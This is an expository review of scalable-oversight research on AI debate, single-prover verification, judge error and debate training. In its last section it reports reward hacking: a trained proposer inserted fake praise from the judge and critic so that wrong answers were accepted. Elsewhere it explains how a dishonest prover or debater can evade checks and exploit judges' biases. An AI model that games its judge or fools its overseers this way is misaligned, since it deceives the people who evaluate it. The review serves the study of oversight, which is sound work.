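*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no single-prover method works for every computation, even if it avoids algebra. The paper was motivated by recursive proofs, where a circuit has to contain the hash function, but the theorem also applies to overseeing AI. If a computation makes t queries to a random oracle, the verifier must make a number of queries proportional to t, so it saves almost nothing. This holds even if the proof is interactive and the prover has limited computing power.

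Suppose a procedure collects 1,000 yes-or-no judgments and reports whether the number of yeses is even. A cheating prover can pretend that one judgment went the other way and then act exactly as an honest prover would if that were true. A complete protocol must accept this behavior when the judgment really did go the other way, so the verifier can detect the cheating only by asking about that judgment. If it asks about ten judgments, it has a 1% chance of catching the prover, and it needs to ask about 500 for a 50% chance.

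Debate avoids this problem because an honest Bob also knows the judgments and can point to the altered one, and a single question is enough to check it. The theorem also assumes a random oracle, whose answers have no pattern. Human judgments do have patterns, so a single-prover method could exist that relies on some property of the judgments or of the computation that uses them.

### Doing without the second debater

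Chen and colleagues looked for such properties because they distrust debate's assumptions that the two models are equally capable, that both have the right incentives, and that one of them is truthful. They worry most about the last assumption, because it depends on the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would produce a truthful model rather than assuming it would, so the objection is strongest against using debate on models whose training may have failed.

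The first property they use is robustness. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed. The version of their protocol that asks the fewest questions goes like this:

1. The prover carries out the instructions and records every question for the human, with the answer. It sends a cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to this record.
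2. It proves, with Kilian's method from 1992, that the instructions lead to the claimed result if the recorded answers are right.
3. The verifier picks entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to the human.

The second step involves no human judgment, because the recorded answers are now ordinary data that the algebraic methods can work on. The third step relies on robustness. If the computation is 5% robust and the claimed result is false, more than 5% of the recorded answers must be wrong. Forty random checks then have about a 13% chance of missing every wrong answer, and 270 checks have less than a one-in-a-million chance. These probabilities are the same whether the record contains ten thousand judgments or a billion.

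Robustness resembles the stability that prover-estimator debate requires, but debate needs stability for completeness, whereas the single-prover protocol needs robustness for soundness. Suppose 30 of 60 studies support a drug. A prover that alters one entry can claim a majority of 31, and a verifier that checks 15 entries will miss the change three times out of four. The verifier can't tell that the case is this close, because it hasn't checked the other 45 entries.

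Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption because people make mistakes, so a result that a few different answers would overturn isn't worth much. But their opening example, a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct, is not obviously robust. If one passage in 200 is bad, a prover needs to misreport only that one, and 40 random checks miss it 80% of the time, whereas an honest opponent in a debate would point to it.

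They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. The simplest version of this doesn't work. If a result depends on every one of 1,000 judgments, a prover has to falsify one judgment, or 0.1% of the record. If three people answer each question, the record has 3,000 answers, and falsifying two of them, or 0.07%, is enough. Accidental errors rarely fall on the same question twice, but a prover can choose to falsify two answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues list a proper theory of redundancy among their open problems.

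The other property is structure in the oracle itself. If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial that people can evaluate at any point, the verifier needs to ask it only one question, and the computation needn't be robust. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point, gives the oracle the first polynomial's value there, and checks that the oracle returns the second polynomial's value. As in sum-check, if any of the answers were false, the check would almost certainly fail at a random point.

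A database can be extended to such a polynomial if something can supply the extension's values at the extra points. Doing the same for human judgment would require collecting all the judgments, so this protocol suits oversight of models that look things up.

Both kinds of protocol, like doubly-efficient debate, also require the verifier to have the instructions for the computation, even if it is too weak to carry them out. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when nobody can write those instructions, which is the case for much of what people would want a superhuman model to do.

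### Rewinding the prover

Kilian used a cryptographic fingerprint to stop the prover from making up its PCP to suit the questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) does the same by rewinding the prover so that it forgets earlier questions.

Whoever runs an AI model can save its state and restore it later. In one protocol that relies on this, the prover computes its long proof but doesn't send it. The verifier asks for one symbol, restores the model to its state when it finished the proof, and asks for another. The model doesn't see what else the verifier asked, so its answers can't depend on the other questions, just as if they came from a fixed text. This is like questioning suspects in separate rooms, except that it needs only one model. Barnes and Christiano used saved copies of a debater in the same way for cross-examination.

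The verifier then samples human judgments as before, and the number it needs is still proportional to 1/ε, but the protocol improves on the earlier one in other ways. It uses no cryptography, so it is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The honest prover's work grows only in proportion to the length of the computation. After the verifier reads the instructions, the rest of its work doesn't depend on that length, apart from small factors.

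Guan and colleagues give another reason to avoid cryptography. They cite AI-discovered results from 2026 against the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about which problems are hard, and a faster attack on elliptic curves that builds on those results. A method for overseeing powerful AI could fail if it relied on problems that powerful AI might solve.

Rewinding is also faster. Because a live verifier sees every failed attempt, Guan and colleagues consider 40 bits of security enough, compared with about 128 for a Fiat–Shamir proof. They rebuilt Flock, a state-of-the-art proof system for batches of hash computations, with rewinding in place of its cryptography, and the prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster.

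The protocol is sound only if the model has no memory outside the saved state. A model that could write to a file or reach another server could leave itself a record of the earlier questions. Agents often need such access to do their work, so an operator would have to cut it off during the proof. The analysis also leaves out the overhead of saving and restoring, although each restoration of a large model means copying its state.

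Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on the handwritten digits from the 2018 debate experiment, and the same kind of six-pixel classifier served as the oracle. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and checked whether most of its verdicts agreed on a given digit. As the number of sets rose from 256 to about 67 million, the number of questions the verifier asked stayed between 74 and 80, and its chance of accepting a false result was less than one in a trillion. At the largest size, the prover took about 60 times as long as the plain computation.

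The test shows that the software works, but only on a very easy case. The team chose 50 images on which the result was robust. They point out that for a simple majority, the verifier could have sampled about as many verdicts without the prover. A prover is useful only when the computation does something more complicated with the verdicts, and nobody has yet tested such a task.

| Protocol | Questions to the human | Main conditions |
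|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, basic version | 1 | One debater is honest and can predict human answers |
| Chen and colleagues, with cryptography | About 1/ε | Robust computation, prover with limited computing power |
| Chen and colleagues, without cryptography | About d/ε | Robust computation |
| Chen and colleagues, structured oracle | 1 | Oracle is a low-degree polynomial, prover with limited computing power |
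| Guan and colleagues | About 1/ε | Robust computation, prover with no outside memory |

(Here d is the number of successive stages at which later questions depend on earlier answers. The counts leave out constants and small factors, including the repetitions needed for a very small soundness error.)

The prover must not know in advance which judgments the verifier will check. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, removed the interaction from single-prover oversight but had to keep the choice of checks in a secret key that only the verifier holds. They proved that without such a secret, a verifier that uses no randomness of its own and only short public parameters must ask many questions, even when the computation is robust.

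They also give a way to make proofs that anybody can check. The oracle signs each answer, and the prover proves that it has valid signatures for all of them. The computation then needn't be robust, and the verifier asks no questions. This suits a database that can sign answers automatically. With human judgment it would save no work, because a person would have to give and sign every answer the computation uses.

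### Judges who make the same mistake

In all these protocols, the right answer to a leaf question is whatever the oracle returns. The digit classifier was wrong about 40% of the time, and the protocol guaranteed only that the prover had reported the classifier's outputs faithfully. Similarly, when the oracle is human judgment and people are mistaken about a question, even a perfectly sound protocol will confirm their mistaken answer.

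Taking a majority vote reduces error when judges err independently, but not when they all err on the same questions. Suppose each judge is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority of three judges is wrong 10.4% of the time, the majority of five 5.8%, and the majority of eleven 1.2%. If every judge is instead wrong on the same fifth of the questions and right on the rest, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, however many judges vote.

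Real errors are probably a mixture of shared and independent ones. If one question in ten misleads everybody and the judges' other mistakes are independent, with the same 20% average, eleven judges bring the error down to just over 10%, and adding more judges can't bring it below 10%.

In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the top models shared most of their mistakes. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Voudouris and colleagues have shown that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that more diverse juries may help. Diversity helps only if the added judges correctly decide cases that the others get wrong.

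Shared errors are more dangerous in a debate than in an exam, because a debater can choose the questions. Suppose a judge gets 99% of leaf questions right and an argument has 100 steps. Alice needs only one false step, and she can build her argument so that it falls on a question the judge gets wrong. An honest Bob points to the false step, but the judge rules that it is correct. If Alice can do this every time, the judge is wrong in every debate she chooses to win dishonestly, even though the judge would still score 99% on a test of ordinary questions.

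Training rewards whatever wins, so it can lead Alice to the judge's weak spots even if she doesn't plan it and nobody, including her, knows where they are. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly predicts that, in AI-generated research, optimisation would leave mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

The protocols differ in how much judge error they tolerate. The 2018 theorem assumes a judge who never errs. Doubly-efficient debate allows raters to disagree, but it takes the proportion who say yes as the truth, so a mistake that most people make is correct by definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the problem of systematic errors in human input.

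Robust computations offer more protection. If changing any 5% of the answers doesn't change the result, then people can be wrong about up to 5% of the questions without affecting it, even if they all make the same mistakes. When the instructions fix the questions, the prover can't steer towards the ones people get wrong. Researchers could also estimate the error rate on those questions beforehand, where they can establish the right answers.

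### Letting Bob overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) tries to give debate similar protection. Irving assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. To model these errors, Irving lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, mark up to a fraction ε of the questions before the debate. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob decides the answer instead of the judge.

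In the earlier drug example, Bob has to overturn ten of Alice's 40 favourable studies. If ε is 15% of the 60 questions, he can mark only nine, so Alice still wins. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors of the permitted size. The judge's real errors are one such set, so they can't make a false claim win. However, Alice also loses with true claims whose support is too fragile.

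Bob's set of marked questions may be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question comes up, the judge asks Cliff whether it is marked and then resets him so he can't adapt his answers to the debate. The judge also asks Cliff about a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't mark too many. Guan and colleagues later used the same ability to save and reset a copy to bind a single prover. Irving mainly worries that Cliff would have to think through an enormous number of possibilities in advance.

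A harder problem is what to measure ε against. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could concentrate on strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. The rule then works only if Bob may mark all of them. Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on the post that Bob could then win every debate on a narrow subject, whatever the truth. If the total is a million questions of every kind, 1% is 10,000, so Bob can mark all 60 that matter to the drug.

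Researchers could avoid this by measuring ε on the questions that trained debaters ask, which they can observe from the debaters' behaviour. But people would then have to be right about 99% of the questions that debaters still ask after training against human judges, which is a much stronger assumption than being right about 99% of ordinary questions.

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could know ε when there are no correct answers to compare with. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes supply better answers. Otherwise, he said, researchers could raise ε until debate stops making progress on useful tasks and then lower it slightly, though he conceded that this option was not "amazing". That procedure finds the largest ε at which debate still makes progress, which may be smaller than people's actual error rate.

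### Learning from a judge who errs

Even occasional errors by the judge may do disproportionate damage during training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that earlier theory mostly assumes that the debaters already know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters have to learn this one debate at a time, seeing only whether the judge accepted the argument they made and never the correct answer.

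In ordinary online learning, where a learner is told the answer after each prediction, a good learner makes roughly 100 extra mistakes if 100 of those answers are wrong. Lechner and colleagues constructed debate problems that a learner can master with d mistakes when the judge is always right. If the judge errs in k debates, every learner makes on the order of d times k mistakes. With d = 10 and a judge who errs in 100 of 10,000 debates, the learner makes on the order of 1,000 mistakes, so a 1% error rate in the judge leads to an error rate of around 10% in the learner.

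These are worst cases, in which the wrong verdicts can fall wherever they do the most harm. Training on real questions might go much better. It could also go worse, either because the judge is wrong more often or because a debater that benefits from the judge's errors has a reason to seek them out.

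## Debates judged by people: what the experiments found

Two studies from October 2026 measured how well people judge debates between AI models. In one, debaters won votes with rhetorical tricks. In the other, people judged more accurately after a debate than before it. Both used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell when a judge was wrong.

### Tricks in detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect who had looked guiltiest to earlier readers. Each debater spoke three times, first to describe the case, then to argue, then to reply. The models were told to interpret the story's facts without inventing any. The judges had not read the story.

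The team then rewrote one side's arguments and replies to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They made the speeches longer, filled them with technical language, added logical fallacies, or moved a piece of information earlier so that it would influence how judges interpreted the rest. The rewritten side accused the culprit in half of the altered debates and the innocent suspect in the other half. Including one unaltered debate per story, there were 68 debates. The analysis covers 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents if they named the culprit.

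Using a trick raised a side's share of the votes by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The first speaker won 67% of the votes when it used a trick and 50% when its opponent did. The effect of one trick compared with none is roughly half of that 17-point difference. Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but too few people judged each kind to confirm any one of these effects.

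About 30% of the judges could say afterwards which side had used a trick. Those judges voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, so noticing a trick may help people resist it.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the difference could also have arisen because the culprit was easier to identify in the first two. If the two groups were about equal in size, overall accuracy was about 52%, little better than chance.

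A more important limitation of the experiment is that the team rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged. Nobody in the debate could point out a fallacy or object to the jargon, which is what Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal relies on an opponent to do. The result therefore shows that people are susceptible to these tricks, but not how well a debate protects them when the opponent can answer.

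Liu and colleagues also kept only the altered debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models towards the trick and none away from it, which may have made the effect larger than a typical attempt would produce. But the debaters knew nothing about the individual judges and had not been trained to persuade them.

### Before and after a debate

The other study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, covers 507 human judgments on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. In one question, judges had to decide whether the supercomputer Frontier was, in 2022, the first public machine to do a billion billion calculations a second or only a much slower step toward that speed.

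Judges first chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned one of the statements, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers recruited judges so that about half began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

For comparison, another group talked to a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one of the two statements. Debate researchers call this consultancy and use it as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, in which a person rates one model's answer without hearing an opponent. Two more groups read a debate and then discussed it, either with other people or with two AI models.

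| What the judges did | Right before | Right after debate or adviser | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Read a debate, then talked with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then talked with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

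The main result, a rise in judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, was statistically significant but probably overstates the benefit of the debate. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it. All the other groups started at about 50%, so this one was probably unlucky with its first answers. If the debate had taught these judges nothing and they had all guessed again, they would have scored about 50%, an apparent gain of nearly nine points.

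Three groups answered the same question before and after a debate. Their average accuracy, weighted by group size, rose from about 48% to about 59%. With more than 300 people, that gain is unlikely to be luck, so around ten points is a safer estimate than sixteen. After the intervention, the main debate group (92 people) did about nine points better than the single-adviser group (80 people), but with groups this small, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

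Judges who had been less sure of their first answer gained about four points more from the debate than confident ones, although this difference wasn't statistically significant either. Confidence after the debate was more informative. Across the main debate group and the group that talked with other people, judges were right 61.3% of the time. When they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold. A developer could train a model on those verdicts alone, but this would mean discarding nearly three quarters of the human work.

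Some judges answered a question related to the one debated, to test whether a debate changes what people believe about a topic in general. For example, a judge might read about American policy on supersonic aircraft and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as judges who answered the debated question itself, but there were too few of them to show that this was better than guessing.

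### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also combined individual verdicts into majority votes. Groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by the judges' confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The researchers describe these as the largest gains in the study.

Much of the apparent gain comes from the low starting point. Before the debate, individual judges were right slightly less than half the time, and a majority vote pushes accuracy that is already below half even lower. After the debate, they were right 61.3% of the time. An ordinary vote raised that by about one point, and a weighted vote by about four.

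Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy. In the mixed groups, where each person discussed it with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose by less than three points, which chance could easily explain. Each model was assigned to defend one of the two statements, which made the discussion rather like a second debate, so the result is weak evidence about a jury on which the models are free to give their own opinions.

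### When only the debaters can read the text

Most earlier experiments used reading comprehension tasks in which only the debaters read the story, so they knew more than the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by the researcher Julian Michael, describes a version with stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words and two possible answers to each question. A judge who guessed would be right half the time, while someone who had read the story should usually know the answer. If debate works, the judge should do nearly as well as that reader.

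The debaters may quote the story, and the system certifies that each quotation is genuine. Suppose the question is why a character left home. The dishonest debater says she had quarrelled with her father and quotes an angry exchange between them. The honest debater quotes a later passage in which she explains that she had been offered work in another city. The judge knows that both passages are in the story and only has to decide which one answers the question. A dishonest debater can quote selectively but can't invent evidence, and its opponent can supply what it left out.

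Judges of open questions have no verified quotations to rely on. If one debater says that Frontier reached a billion billion calculations a second and the other denies it, a judge who knows nothing about supercomputers has to decide who sounds more trustworthy. Verified quotations therefore remove much of the difficulty that debate would face in practice, where the disputed facts often aren't in any text that both sides accept.

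According to Carro and colleagues, the first results came from two 2022 papers by Alicia Parrish's team, which reported that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions about stories. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could use a text hidden from the judge.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced human debaters with AI models and made them more persuasive, for instance by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 candidate arguments and using the best. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. With a single adviser, judges became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive, because it also got more agreement when it was wrong. Human judges did better than model judges in every format.

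These results suggested that debate would become safer as models improved. The 2026 studies make that less certain. In Carro's experiment, the debaters had no hidden text to quote to the judge. Debate still helped, but judges were wrong about four times in ten. In the detective stories, the text was hidden, but judges had to trust each debater's account of it, and persuasive writing won votes for honest and dishonest debaters alike.

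### The single adviser as a yardstick

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied people who already had strong opinions. The 68 judges assessed claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Judges could question the debaters and advisers, which were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources.

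Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with an adviser. Mainstream and sceptical judges each gained about seven points from debate. With the adviser, accuracy fell considerably among mainstream judges, to 55.9%, but rose to 64.3% among sceptical judges. Debate was therefore clearly better than the adviser only for mainstream judges.

The adviser did so badly partly because the researchers made it argue for a false answer half the time. Of the judges who started with the right answer and heard the adviser argue for a false one, only 49.3% kept the right answer. In a debate, they would also have heard someone defend the right answer.

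Judges in both conditions were overconfident, though less so after a debate. A Brier score measures how far stated probabilities are from what turns out to be true, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Rahman's judges did slightly better than that after debates, scoring 0.231, and worse after sessions with an adviser, scoring 0.335.

An adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline, since real models are usually right on questions like these. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested conditions closer to normal use. They gave 192 people difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and told them that the model was usually but not always right. All of them could talk to the model, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

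Reading both sides made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, where oversight matters most, but the benefit was too small to produce an overall advantage. In a second experiment, people checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

Accuracy in Carro's study looks less impressive by the same standard. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, chose the true statement about 85% of the time without a debate, whereas 57.6% of judges were right after hearing one. Someone who just asked the model would have done far better. Debate therefore recovered only a small part of what the debaters presumably knew, although people would need debate precisely when they had reason to doubt that a model would tell them the truth.

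Showing people more of a model's reasoning can make them worse at catching its errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Without help, panels of three were right on 36.7% of the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong. When they saw the model's three best answers, with reasons for each, they were right on 20.6%.

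This was not a debate, and because the comparison was observational, something other than the assistance may explain part of the drop. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will pick the right answer whenever they are shown it. On one set of questions about deception, when the model's first choice was wrong and another listed answer was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. The model had given a reason for each answer but had not argued against the others, as a debater would have.

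### Tasks, judges and incentives

The results of the two October studies are compatible, though they seem to disagree about whether debate works. Liu and colleagues didn't ask for a verdict before the debate, so they couldn't tell whether the debate had helped. Carro and colleagues didn't give either debater a special trick. Debate could improve accuracy on average while still favoring whichever side writes more persuasively. If the liar in Carro's main experiment had a trick worth 8.6 points, accuracy would fall from 57.6% to about 49%, although nobody has tested whether the trick would have the same effect there.

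Differences between tasks are probably the main reason the results differ. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief. They offer this to explain why their model judges gained so little, but it also fits the success of the hidden-story experiments, where the judge starts with no information. It fits less well with Rahman's results, where people with opposite views about COVID-19 gained equally.

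The choice of judges may matter less than one might expect. The recent teams all recruited through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies, yet their judges' accuracy ranged from near chance in the detective stories to 70% on COVID-19. No experiment has given the same debates to these people and to experienced judges, so the value of training is unknown. In Liu's results, judges who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Telling judges to focus on such evidence might help, or the judges who cited it may simply have been more careful.

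Incentives are the least realistic part of all these experiments. Fifty cents may not be enough to make people think carefully. More importantly, the debaters had nothing at stake. They were models told to defend an assigned answer, after training that had mostly taught them to be truthful. Carro and colleagues required the dishonest debater to keep to a consistent false position because it might otherwise have started agreeing with its opponent, which a debater trained to win would not do.

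AI models are already very persuasive without that training. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in 18,978 conversations. The models beat professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the human experts chose their topics and prepared in advance. The models' advantage seemed to come from producing more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match a model that had to write at human speed and length.

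Both sides in an AI debate have this ability, so it does not necessarily favour the liar. It still suggests that limits on length matter, particularly since length had the highest estimate of the four tricks in the detective stories. But a limit also restricts the honest debater, who may need the space to explain why a simple false claim is wrong.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the kind of debate that the theory describes. An error rate of 30% or 40% would far exceed the small fraction that *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* allows for, but that limit applies to leaf questions. In these experiments, judges ruled on a whole short debate, with no attempt to narrow the dispute to something they could check. Barnes and Christiano did narrow it in their trials with physics questions, but encountered obfuscated arguments.

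### Judge hacking

Carro and colleagues use the term judge hacking, which they credit to Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), for a model learning to exploit its judge's biases. This requires a judge who responds to something other than the truth and a training process through which the model learns what that is. Liu and colleagues showed that human judges can be swayed in this way, but the researchers wrote the tricks into the debates themselves. None of these experiments trained debaters on human verdicts, so they can't show how quickly a model would discover such tricks or whether it would find better ones. With a weak model as judge, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, saw a debater learn to win by attacking correct answers in harsh, emotional language.

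If both debaters learn the same tricks, the effects might cancel out. Liu and colleagues couldn't test this because they never gave a trick to both sides at once. Even if the effects did cancel out, the debaters would be putting effort into style that could have gone into evidence. And they might not cancel out, because a debater with the facts on its side needs tricks less than a debater without the facts.

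Researchers can design experiments to limit the biases they know about. Carro and colleagues capped the length of each turn and showed every debate in both orders to different judges, so the order didn't favour the truth or the lie overall. Neither measure would help against a bias nobody had thought to test.

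## Debates judged by weaker AI models, and debate used in training

Under the 2018 proposal, a model trained to predict human verdicts would judge most of the debates in training. The practical case for a model judge has grown stronger since then. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about an experiment described below, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that an AI agent can produce millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in one attempt at a task. People can't read fast enough to reward all the attempts that training requires. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current models to reward the next generation, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

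Debaters can learn to exploit the flaws of a fixed judge. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, including arguments that the judge was wrong to accept. Earning reward through such errors instead of by doing the task is called reward hacking, and judge hacking is one form of it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find the judge's flaws unless something else in the training prevents this, and they hope that an opposing debater can do so.

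### When a critic helps a weak judge

Researchers can test, without any training, whether debate helps a weak model judge a stronger one. Zachary Kenton and others did so in 2024 on tasks that included mathematics, programming and logic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that their gains over a single adviser were smaller than those in the experiments where only the debaters could read the text.

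*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, used newer models and tasks that a program can mark. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A critic said whether it agreed and why, and then each made another statement. A weaker model from the same company judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the judge also ruled after hearing only the proposer defend its solution, and after seeing the solution with no argument. The proposer always defended its own answer, whereas in many experiments with human judges, a single adviser has to argue for a false answer half the time.

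The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver uses a few examples to work out how one grid of coloured squares turns into another. The last column of the table compares debate with the single adviser.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
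| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be chance. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to a judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. It also favors judges whose verdicts are evenly split. If half the solutions were right, a judge that accepted half of them at random would score 50, while one that accepted 90% at random would score about 40. Debate could therefore raise the score just by making judges reject more solutions. But the improvement seems real, because where debate helped, judges accepted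 wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. For example, if a critic says that a program fails when the input is zero, the judge can check by tracing the program with that input, or it can merely note that the critic disagrees. In a review of correct verdicts, the judges that benefited had nearly always done some checking themselves. The gpt-oss judge did some checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The same two pairs of models met neither condition, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two conditions.

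The judges that benefited from a critic scored within three points of the critic itself. This closeness is an improvement only if the critic gives its real opinion. In this setup, the critic was free to agree and was not being trained to win. Its statements after the first made no measurable difference.

### Training a debater against a judge

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave the first evidence that training models to debate can make their judge more accurate. The debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about stories, so the experiment couldn't show whether such training leads a model to choose better answers.

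Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this in August 2026 on competition mathematics. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. Only the first model learned during training. Each debate had three steps:

1. The proposer writes a solution.
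2. The critic replies in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.

The proposer's reward is its share of the votes, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes favor the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the baseline runs, the judge saw the solution without a critique. Another run rewarded correct answers directly, to show how much the model could learn without a judge's errors. The researchers knew the correct answers in every run, but in all the other runs they used them only to measure the results.

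They measured reward hacking by the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives a correlation of 0.63. If training then teaches the proposer to be more convincing, the judge might accept 69 right solutions and 25 wrong ones. The share it accepts rises from 75% to 94%, so the proposer earns more reward without solving any more problems, and the correlation falls to 0.29.

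The baseline runs followed this pattern. Reward kept rising while the correlation fell, and accuracy peaked and then declined. The proposer learned to add fake remarks from the judge or the critic to its solutions. In one example, it gave a wrong answer to a counting problem, then wrote that the critic "can't find flaws" and that the judge would find the logic clean. The judge accepted the answer. Such remarks appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%.

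With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap, though that is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues care more about the stability, because on tasks with no known answers a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

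Some of the delay in hacking may have come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower training doesn't obviously explain why the proposer stopped writing fake verdicts, though, since they appeared early in the baseline.

The judge's instructions put the burden of proof on the proposer. A solution can use standard undergraduate mathematics without proving it. If it cites a more advanced result without a complete proof, the judge must mark the solution incorrect, because the proposer might have made the result up. This rule favors soundness over completeness, since a correct answer that relies on a real but unproved theorem is also marked incorrect. The rule was the same with and without a critic, so it can't explain the difference between the two conditions.

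The instructions also tell the judge to rule only on the final answer. A flawed solution can still reach the right answer, so a judge that finds a flaw may have to solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that the judge only has to check something small.

### The critic hacks the judge too

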